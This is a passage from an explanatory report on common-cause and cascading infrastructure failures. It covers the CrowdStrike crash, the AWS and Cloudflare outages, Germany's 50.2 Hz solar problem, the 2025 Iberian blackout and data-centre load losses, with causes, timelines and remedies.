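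In February 2024 a new sensor version added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. As CrowdStrike explained in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch was harmless while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor didn't need to look up a value. The tests used a wildcard there, and so did the four patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April. On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to look up a 21st value to compare with it, it read memory beyond the end of its list.

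If an ordinary program had made this error, Windows would have closed it and kept running. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer. Microsoft confirmed the memory error from crash reports, and its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. Kernel software can see activity across the whole system, starts early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, and is hard for intruders to switch off. The drawback is that it "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

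Before release, a CrowdStrike program called the Content Validator checked each new pattern against the definition. But the definition gave the wrong number of fields, so the faulty pattern passed. The stress test had not caught the problem either, because its pattern matched any value in every field. The two safeguards looked independent but missed the same error, much like the backups that Hagen found failing together in nuclear plants. CrowdStrike also took the success of the four earlier releases as a reason to trust the new patterns, although none of those releases had used the 21st field.

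### Why withdrawing the file repaired nothing

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file could crash any Windows computer that received it in that time and ran a sensor version from February 2024 or later. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were switched off. The release came just after midnight in New York, which probably spared many American office PCs but not the machines that airlines and hospitals run all night.

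Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, but it did not explain its method. By its count this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file prevented crashes on other computers but did not fix those that already had it. The sensor stores its pattern files on the computer's disk and loads early whenever Windows starts, so an affected machine crashed, restarted, read the same file and crashed again, usually before it could download a corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million systems caught in such loops.

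The repair was simple but slow. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, it meant starting the machine in safe mode, in which Windows loads only essential software, and deleting the file. Somebody had to do this at the keyboard of most office computers, and if the disk was encrypted, they first needed a long recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand people working for a year. The true figure was lower, because administrators could repair many virtual servers by script. Microsoft still needed a recovery tool and more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024).

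CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but the cleanup took more than ten days. The company reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July. That was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

### Flights, hospitals and losses

The failure grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. Airlines around the world cancelled about 5,000 flights on the first day. Most American carriers recovered fairly quickly, but Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. It said its crew-tracking program could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Delta put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which pointed out that other airlines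 with the same problem had recovered much faster.

The best measurement of the damage comes from hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego regularly probed the parts of American hospitals' networks that are visible from the internet, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Of the 2,232 hospitals they could measure, 759, about a third, lost at least one service. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that more than a fifth of the outages involved services used directly by patients or the people treating them. Managers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, learned from the outage that staff needed to be better prepared to work on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

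The study's count could be too low or too high. The researchers could not see failures on internal machines, such as bedside computers, so they may have missed many. But CrowdStrike objected that they had not checked whether the disrupted networks used its software, and that Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. The study also measured whether computers responded, not whether patients were harmed.

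Estimates of the financial loss are weaker. Digital Health Insights gives $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500 and close to $2 billion for health care, but does not explain its method. Within days of the failure, Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, put the direct loss of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Such a model multiplies assumptions about who used the software, how long each company was down and what an hour of downtime costs. It leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the passengers who slept in airports. The figures are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

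### A common cause first, a cascade afterwards

People often call the CrowdStrike failure a cascade, but its first stage was a common-cause failure, because none of the 8.5 million computers crashed as a result of another crashing. It is also fair to describe the event as a cascade with a single step, from CrowdStrike to all 8.5 million computers. Under either description, the only link that anyone could usefully have interrupted was the one between CrowdStrike and its customers. Releasing the update gradually would have prevented almost all of the damage, although gradual release does nothing against a worm. Barriers between office computers slow a worm down but would not have helped here.

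The cascade came later, among organisations. When an airline's computer crashes, passengers can't check in, the aircraft leaves late or not at all, and its crew is then in the wrong city for the next flight. Delta's trouble with its crew program continued after the computers restarted, because the crews were still in the wrong cities. A shop whose tills still worked could lose sales if its bank's systems were down. This stage unfolded over hours and days, so people had time to respond, and how well they responded made a large difference.

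### Monoculture and the price of variety

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, published in September 2003, eight months after Slammer, made the best-known case against software monoculture. Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists argued that when nearly all computers run the same software, one flaw exposes nearly all of them, and an attack can spread from one to the next. They accused Microsoft of tying its products together so tightly that customers could hardly leave, and they wanted governments to force more variety, above all in critical industries. The paper was controversial, partly because its publisher was a trade association that included Microsoft's rivals. Geer lost his job at a security company that had worked for Microsoft.

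Geer and his colleagues were mainly thinking of attackers. The CrowdStrike failure shows that a monoculture can also fail without an attack, and that the shared product can be the software companies install to keep attackers out.

To see what variety can achieve, suppose that several security products have equal shares of all computers. In any given week, each product has a 1 percent chance, independent of the others, of a faulty update that crashes every machine using it.

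| Products in use | Average share of machines down | Chance that some machines fail | Share hit by one faulty update | Chance that all machines fail in the same week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 25% | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | practically zero |

Using a variety of products leaves the average damage unchanged but replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones. This helps when working machines can stand in for the failed ones. If two hospitals in a city use different products, ambulances can drive to the one that still works. But it hurts when everything has to work at once. A hospital that uses one product on its records server and another on its ward computers needs both, so it is out of action about twice as often as it would be with one product everywhere.

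Variety can also weaken security. An intruder often needs only one way into a network, and two products give him two sets of flaws to search. The company must also train people on both and keep both up to date. Large suppliers, meanwhile, learn from attacks on many customers. CrowdStrike advertises that when it spots a technique at one customer, it looks for it at all the others, which no customer could do alone. CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible that a company learns more when it sees more attacks. Two rival products that both run in the Windows kernel are also still exposed to a flaw in Windows, so buying different brands does not always provide real variety.

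Vinge's trust in varied software held up in this case. More than 99 percent of Windows machines kept working, as did Mac and Linux computers. But variety across the world doesn't ensure variety within one company or industry. An airline that has installed the same sensor on all its computers is no better protected than if the whole world had installed it. Companies buy software this way because one contract is cheaper and easier to manage than three.

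### Amazon's empty address record

A customer of a cloud provider may share something closer than a copy of the same software. It may depend on the same running service. DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents to customers and also uses inside its own systems. On 20 October 2025 DynamoDB became unreachable in US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives a detailed account. (The times below are UTC. In Seattle it was still the evening of the 19th when the trouble began.)

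Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, just as browsers found Dyn's customers. The addresses change constantly as Amazon adds and removes equipment, so two kinds of program keep the record up to date. A Planner writes plans that specify which addresses to list, and three Enactors in separate locations apply them. Amazon runs three so that updates continue if one fails.

The outage began when two Enactors got in each other's way:

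1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran into unusual delays and worked slowly through its list of addresses.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of them quickly and started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.
3. At that moment the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
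4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. This removed every address from the record.

The record was empty from 06:48, and the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Both Enactors had followed their instructions, and the harm came only from their timing. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, including his warning about backups, because the conflict could not have happened with a single Enactor.

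Engineers had found the cause by 07:38 and restored the addresses by 09:25, but the outage lasted until 21:20. Nearly 12 of its 14.5 hours came after Amazon had fixed the original fault.

The main obstacle was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Those already running kept running, but to start new ones, a management program must hold a "lease" on the physical server, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases slowly expired. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew a huge number of them at once and went into what AWS calls congestive collapse.

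Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the manager can set up 1,000 leases a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 100,000 servers are waiting. The first 5,000 servers get leases, but the other 95,000 attempts expire and those servers rejoin the queue. If the manager still has to work through the expired attempts, that takes 95 minutes, and the new attempts expire in the meantime. Renewals for the first 5,000 servers are stuck in the same queue, so those leases lapse too, and no server keeps a lease even though the manager is working at full speed. If someone empties the queue and then admits fewer than 5,000 servers at a time, every attempt succeeds.

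Amazon's engineers did much the same, but they had no procedure for this situation and lost time working out what was safe. At 11:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the managers, and by 12:28 every server had its lease. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so many new virtual computers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some of this equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed still more capacity. The engineers had to switch the safeguard off at 16:36.

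heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected Amazon's streaming services and the messaging service Signal, among others. For about an hour and a half, customers around the world who used a particular kind of login could not query Redshift, another Amazon database, because it looked up their details in Virginia. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out customers because it was designed to handle an account system that didn't respond, not one that returned wrong data.

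Using varied software would not have helped a company that relied on DynamoDB in Virginia, just as it did not help Dyn's customers. The failure spread along a chain of dependence and then set off feedback during the recovery. Customers who kept replicas of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. InfoQ (2025) describes a debate among engineers about whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud altogether. Both options cost money every month, while a serious outage may come once in several years.

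### Cloudflare's oversized file

Four weeks later, on 18 November 2025, a file brought down much of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and passing on the rest. One of the filters is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model considers. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its systems rebuild this file every few minutes and send it to every machine in the network because attackers change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike had given the same reason for sending out its patterns.

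At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the file did not specify which part of the database to read, and with the new permissions it returned many features more than once. The model used about 60 features, and the software had a fixed limit of 200. When a file exceeded that limit, the newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. According to Cloudflare's summary, the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the duplicates must have added more than that. The crash was caused by the model's input file, not by an error in the model.

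The failure took about three hours to fix, mostly because it looked like an attack. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose because only part of the database produced bad files at first. Every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like that. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it strengthened the suspicion of an attack, and staff wondered whether the Aisuru botnet was responsible.

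Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. So many people then tried and retried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel that it was overloaded for most of another hour. Everything was back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

An older version of the traffic software, which still handled some customers, received the same bad file. It did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore also blocked real visitors, while customers who did not use it noticed nothing.

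Some customers escaped the outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare, but this also removed Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions that these companies should ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A second supplier is a more useful backup if a company has set it up and tested it before an outage.

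### Staged release and its limits

The main remedy for a common cause that spreads through updates is staged release. The supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, called canaries, then waits and checks for trouble before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A few dozen test machines would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since the file crashed nearly every computer that loaded it.

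Staged release works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction f of machines, the chance that n canaries all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one machine in a thousand, 1,000 canaries miss it 37 percent of the time and 3,000 miss it 5 percent of the time. If the remaining millions then receive the update, thousands of machines fail. Staged release also misses a fault that appears only after the waiting period. It probably would not have prevented Amazon's outage, which came from a rare coincidence of timing in programs that had been running normally.

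When an update protects against an attack, releasing it slowly also gives the attack time to spread. If a full release takes four hours, a botnet that doubles every 75 minutes, as Mirai initially did, grows about ninefold before the release is complete. The delay hardly matters for a worm as fast as Slammer, since nobody could write a detection pattern in time. Security companies therefore have reason to hurry when an attack spreads over hours, but even then, testing the update on their own machines for a few minutes gives the attack little extra time.

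CrowdStrike now releases its patterns in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the faults that had combined in July. The sensor now checks the length of its list before reading from it, the tests use a specific value in every field, and the validator rejects patterns that need more values than the sensor supplies. These repairs prevent the same accident from recurring, and the staged release also guards against unforeseen ones.

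*The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out Microsoft's requirement that its security partners release updates gradually. Microsoft also introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which it presented as a way to remotely repair computers that cannot start (Microsoft, 2024). With it, the clean-up of July 2024 might have taken hours instead of days. Like any automatic update channel, it also needs staged releases.

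The larger change is to move security software out of the kernel, so that an error would crash one program instead of the whole computer. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft made its platform for this generally available in Windows 11, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). CrowdStrike is among the companies that worked on it. Security companies still have to move their products over, so the change will take time to reach most machines. When a product crashes outside the kernel, the computer keeps running without that protection. For an airline this is much better than losing the computer, but it gives an intruder an opportunity.

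The remedy may also reduce the variety of security software. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*, the head of a company that sells Microsoft products said he could see less need for other companies' security tools if Microsoft's own became good enough. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that Microsoft and the security companies agreed at a September 2024 meeting that customers benefit from a choice of products. Whether customers keep that choice depends more on prices and convenience than on such statements.

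Cloudflare's plans after the November outage included treating its own files as cautiously as files from customers and adding more switches to turn features off, but not releasing such files in stages. On 5 December 2025 it had another outage. Engineers hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, made a change through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, websites that carried 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. The older version of the traffic software failed and the new one kept working, the reverse of what happened in November. Two weeks later Cloudflare announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", under which it would release settings in stages, as it already did with programs.

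Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, when an automated clean-up task deleted far more than intended. A badly formed query had returned all customers' address blocks instead of only those awaiting removal. Cloudflare stopped announcing about 1,100 blocks to the rest of the internet, which cut off the services behind them, and took about seven hours to restore everything. Amazon publishes summaries only of its most serious failures, and in July 2026 the latest on AWS's list was still the one from October 2025.

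## Small controllers on the power grid

An automatic safeguard worsened Amazon's outage by removing equipment that still worked. Power grids contain millions of such safeguards, in solar inverters, power stations and large buildings. Each measures the electricity supply at its location and disconnects its equipment when the reading crosses a limit. They are probably the closest existing match to Vinge's embedded processors, because they sense something in the physical world and respond without human intervention. Most exchange no messages, but they still affect one another because each disconnection changes the supply that the others measure.

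### Frequency, voltage and disconnection

The current in a power grid reverses direction many times a second, completing 50 cycles in Europe and 60 in North America. This rate is the frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). The large generators on a grid all turn in step with it. If customers use more power than the power stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If customers use less, the frequency rises. The frequency is practically the same across an interconnected grid, so losing a power station in Portugal also lowers it in Poland.

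Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without delivering net energy. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when it carries a lot, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Power stations can supply or absorb reactive power. Grid operators also install shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

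Too much voltage can destroy equipment, and running far from the normal frequency can damage generators. A protective relay disconnects a machine when voltage or frequency crosses a limit, either at once or after a set delay. In a solar installation, the inverter's software does this. Both act like small circuit breakers, protecting the equipment behind them but removing power or demand from the rest of the grid.

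### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Michael Döring, who worked for the consultancy Ecofys in Berlin, explained how one such setting became dangerous. Under requirements from 2005 and 2006, generators on Germany's low-voltage network, including solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power played almost no role at the time.

The rule was meant to protect repair crews. If a fault cuts off a street while its solar panels keep feeding the wires, a crew may touch a cable that should be dead. An unusual frequency was a simple sign that a section had lost its connection to the main grid. But a single limit shared by very many units endangers the whole interconnected system, as *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, pointed out.

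Germany then installed solar panels very quickly. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the solar capacity that might switch off at once with 9 to 13 large power stations. Europe's balancing reserve could cover a loss of up to 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

The feared sequence would begin on a sunny day with low demand. Some large customers drop off the grid, and the surplus of power pushes the frequency up to 50.2 Hz. Switching off a little solar power would now help, but all the panels with this setting switch off together. A surplus of 2 GW could become a shortage of 17 GW, and the frequency would plunge. On the way down it would reach other old limits, at which more generators disconnect. ENTSO-E estimated how much wind and solar capacity would go at each of the main limits:

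| Frequency at which the units disconnect | Capacity before the retrofits | Capacity after the German and Italian retrofits |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 19.2 GW | 8.7 GW |
| 49.7 Hz | 11.5 GW | 2.3 GW |
| 49.5 Hz | 18.9 GW | 12.5 GW |

At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. In ENTSO-E's simulations, with wind and solar producing at their maximum, this first step could prevent a collapse only if the retrofits were complete.

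The likelihood of the sequence starting depended on the state of the grid. An ordinary disturbance, such as the loss of 2 GW of demand, would probably not have reached any of these limits if the frequency had been within 0.05 Hz of normal beforehand, except when demand was very low. If the frequency had already been further from normal, the likelihood was significant or even high. Larger disturbances also happen. On 4 November 2006, when Germany had few solar panels, the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose to about 51.4 Hz.

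An ordinance that came into force in July 2012 required owners and network operators to change existing installations within three years. Inverters now reduce their output continuously when the frequency is too high, according to Bernd Engel, a grid specialist quoted by Clean Energy Wire. German rules set the reduction at 40 percent of output per hertz above 50.2. If all 19.2 GW had followed this rule, a rise to 50.3 Hz would have removed about 0.8 GW instead of the full amount.

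The repair was cheap compared with a European blackout. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, estimated that changing the solar systems would cost 65 to 175 million euros. The work was slow because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. pv magazine (2014) reported 200,000 completed installations two years after the ordinance, which exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less.

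Nobody can prove that the retrofits prevented a blackout, since one might never have happened anyway, and they did not remove the danger entirely. ENTSO-E wanted no more than 6 GW across continental Europe to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, but estimated that 8.7 GW still would after the German and Italian programmes. Engineers did find the weakness before it caused any damage. It helped that the setting was in a published rule, so anyone could estimate its combined effect from the number of installations.

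### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off electricity to more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

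Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the 472 pages of findings. Shortly after noon, power flows on the grid began to swing back and forth. The first swings came from equipment in southern Spain that converts one kind of current into another. In the second episode, whole regions of Europe swung against each other. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Less power then flowed through more lines, which raised the voltage, though at 12:32 it was still within the normal range.

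| Time | What happened | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
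| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected | |

The first reduction mattered because it also reduced the reactive power that renewable plants were absorbing. Under Spanish rules, most of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt it produces. A cut of 500 MW therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption from a grid whose voltage was already rising. The plants that disconnected near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars.

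Each loss of absorption raised the voltage, and the higher voltage disconnected more plants. The flash crash had the same feedback pattern, with stop orders instead of overvoltage relays. A market may have prompted some of the initial changes in output, since Power Magazine lists schedule changes and market signals among the reasons for such ramps.

An invented example shows why the settings matter. Suppose 20 plants are connected to one part of a grid and each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.4 kilovolts (kV). The branching ratio is 0.4 times the number of plants with limits in each kilovolt. If the 20 limits are spread evenly over 10 kV, there are two per kilovolt, the ratio is 0.8, and a cascade averages about five disconnections, including the first. If they are spread evenly over 4 kV, the ratio is 2 and the cascade can take every plant. Real plants are at different distances from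 one another, so no single figure would apply to all of them.

In Spain the limits were very close to normal operating voltages. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel also found plants whose relays acted earlier than the rules allowed, some with no delay. Many relays measured the voltage inside the plant or its own small network, which can differ from the voltage on the transmission line. The line near Granada was at 417.9 kV just before the first plants there disconnected.

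Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Grid companies could neither see nor control most of these small systems. They learned of the disconnections only from the net demand on local networks, which rose by about 317 MW in the last minute before the first large disconnection. Of everything that failed that day, the rooftop inverters were most like the devices in Vinge's scenario, though they were reacting to the voltage on their own wires and not to messages.

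The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. At 12:32, Spain was using only about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down, and they had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out by hand.

The automatic defences were fast enough and worked as designed, but they protect against a shortage of power rather than excess voltage. They cut off customers when the frequency falls. That is the right response to a shortage, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations showed that heavier spinning machines would not have preserved the connection with Europe either, but that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

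### Starting a dead grid

The grid took far longer to restart than to fail. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants. They connect customers a few at a time, keep supply and demand equal in each small, isolated section of the grid, called an island, and then join the islands. Spain and Portugal also drew on power from France and Morocco. Several islands collapsed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power to these areas from neighbouring ones. The Portuguese grid was complete again at 12:22 a.m. and the Spanish one at about 4 a.m.

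A grid needs communication to restart, and communication needs electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence. In this case, the national grid operators' systems kept working, but voice communication failed at many local network companies and generators. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of independent power for such systems. Solar panels also came back on without coordination, which unbalanced some of the islands.

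The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, later examined nine hydroelectric plants and a local network company. Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* reports that the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but criticised the preparation. The plants had passed tests of starting on their own, but nobody had tested the next step, connecting customers one group at a time. During the recovery, some generators vibrated and shut down because the first groups were too small. Several of the restoration plans dated from 2016 and 2017.

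### The argument over blame

ENTSO-E's page on the investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), shows that the panel was not allowed to assign liability and that its members included people from the Spanish grid operator and regulator, though experts from unaffected countries led the work. The panel named many interacting factors and said that none alone would have brought the system down. This does not mean the factors were equally to blame, because one that could not have caused the blackout alone may still have been necessary for it.

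The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blamed the power stations. Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its legal duty to help control voltage. The panel's findings partly support this. Several large conventional generators fell short of the requirement to meet their reactive-power target at least 75 percent of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly a plant should respond, and a plant that missed the target paid no penalty.

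The power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for running too few conventional plants. A Spanish government committee found in June 2025 that fewer plants able to control voltage were running on the day of the blackout than on any earlier day that year. Red Eléctrica also had the shunt reactors that nobody could switch on in time. A plan that depended entirely on plants complying is hard to excuse if they had often fallen short before.

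The rules were the third target. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, attributes the plants' failure to regulation that had not kept up with how people now run the system. The CNMC had taken nearly five years to approve a procedure that would let renewable plants control voltage. According to Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026), Joan Groizard, the state secretary for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that companies with an interest in the procedure had opposed it. He said the existing rules would have been adequate if everyone had followed them, but admitted that there had been little urgency because nobody had imagined that poor voltage control could shut down the whole country.

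Some people blamed renewable energy for the blackout. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). His statement is fair to the technology, since inverters can control voltage and the panel wants them to do so wherever possible. It is less reassuring about Spain's system, where a large and growing group of generators had instructions to run without responding to the voltage.

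The legal question is still unresolved. In October 2026 Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC planned to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to decide Red Eléctrica's last. By December it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts only three cases in the most serious category, against Iberdrola, ANAT and Redeia, the parent company of Red Eléctrica. A fine will show that a company broke a rule, but not necessarily that the breach contributed to the blackout.

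### Three dips in a minute

Customers can disconnect from a grid as suddenly as power stations can. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, data centres in the eastern United States stopped drawing about 1,500 MW at almost the same moment. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs the event. The review does not name the location, but Stradford (2025), writing for the consultancy TRC, places the event in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

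A lightning arrestor, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Switches at both ends of the line opened and then automatically closed again, as they should, because many faults disappear within a second or so. This one was permanent. Each end tried to reconnect three times, and the first attempts coincided, so the grid had six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

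Data centres protect their computers with batteries that take over when the voltage dips. In most designs, the computers return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, so a single dip disconnects them only briefly. But many of the data centres also had a counter that moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and the site stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

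The grid coped, and no customer lost electricity because of the event. The drop in demand raised the frequency from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supplies reactive power. The event is worrying mainly because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but had neglected sudden losses of demand, and a simultaneous loss of this much demand was new to them.

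The lightning arrestor was the only faulty equipment. The switches and the data centres each followed a sensible rule, but the outcome depended on how the number of attempts the switches made combined with the number of dips the data centres counted. If the switches had given up after the first attempt, there would have been two dips and the counters would not have acted. This fits Perrow's account of interactions that designers cannot easily see. Like the CrowdStrike crash, it was a common-cause failure, and the common element here was a widely copied design choice.

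According to Power Magazine, the choice spread because operators set their limits cautiously and companies then copied the same designs from one campus to the next. Switching to batteries costs an operator nothing, while losing power to a rack of computers is very expensive. Unlike Germany's 50.2 Hz limit, these settings were in private control systems, so a grid planner could not have added them up in advance. NERC learned about the counters by asking the data-centre owners after the event.

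According to Power Magazine, NERC's 2026 State of Reliability report counts two more cases in 2025 in which data centres disconnected over 1,000 MW of load at once, and many smaller ones. The number of such events in Texas has risen since 2023. NERC (2026) has also published a review of cryptocurrency mines, which react to voltage dips in a similar way.

### Rules on staying connected

"Ride-through" is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid through a brief disturbance. Rules that require it shift some risk from the grid to equipment owners, who must accept slightly more exposure to abnormal voltage or frequency. Without such rules, each owner has good reason to disconnect early, just as a depositor has good reason to withdraw money during a bank run.

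The rules for generators are the most developed. Germany's new limits allow small generators to disconnect only below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz, and the European Union adopted common frequency requirements in 2016. The voltage rules are weaker, especially for the smallest installations, and the Iberian panel recommended requiring small solar systems to withstand brief periods of high voltage too. It also recommended that grid operators check relay settings at power stations and investigate unexplained disconnections on ordinary days, so that they find wrong settings before a serious disturbance. Its recommendations are voluntary. In the United States, large wind, solar and battery plants had years of guidance before the federal energy regulator approved a binding ride-through standard in July 2025.

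NERC started with advice on data centres, including the very large ones that companies are now building for AI. In its review of the 2024 event, it advised grid companies to ask large customers for computer models of how their equipment responds to disturbances, to study how much demand could vanish at once, and to watch for such losses. It also advised them to consider these customers when deciding how often a switch should try to reclose a line. Bauer (2025), in slides for the industry, described the counters as a "3 strikes you're out" approach and listed as unresolved whether large customers should have to register with NERC, which can enforce its standards only against registered companies. In September 2025, NERC issued a formal alert with further recommendations, which grid companies had to answer but did not have to follow.

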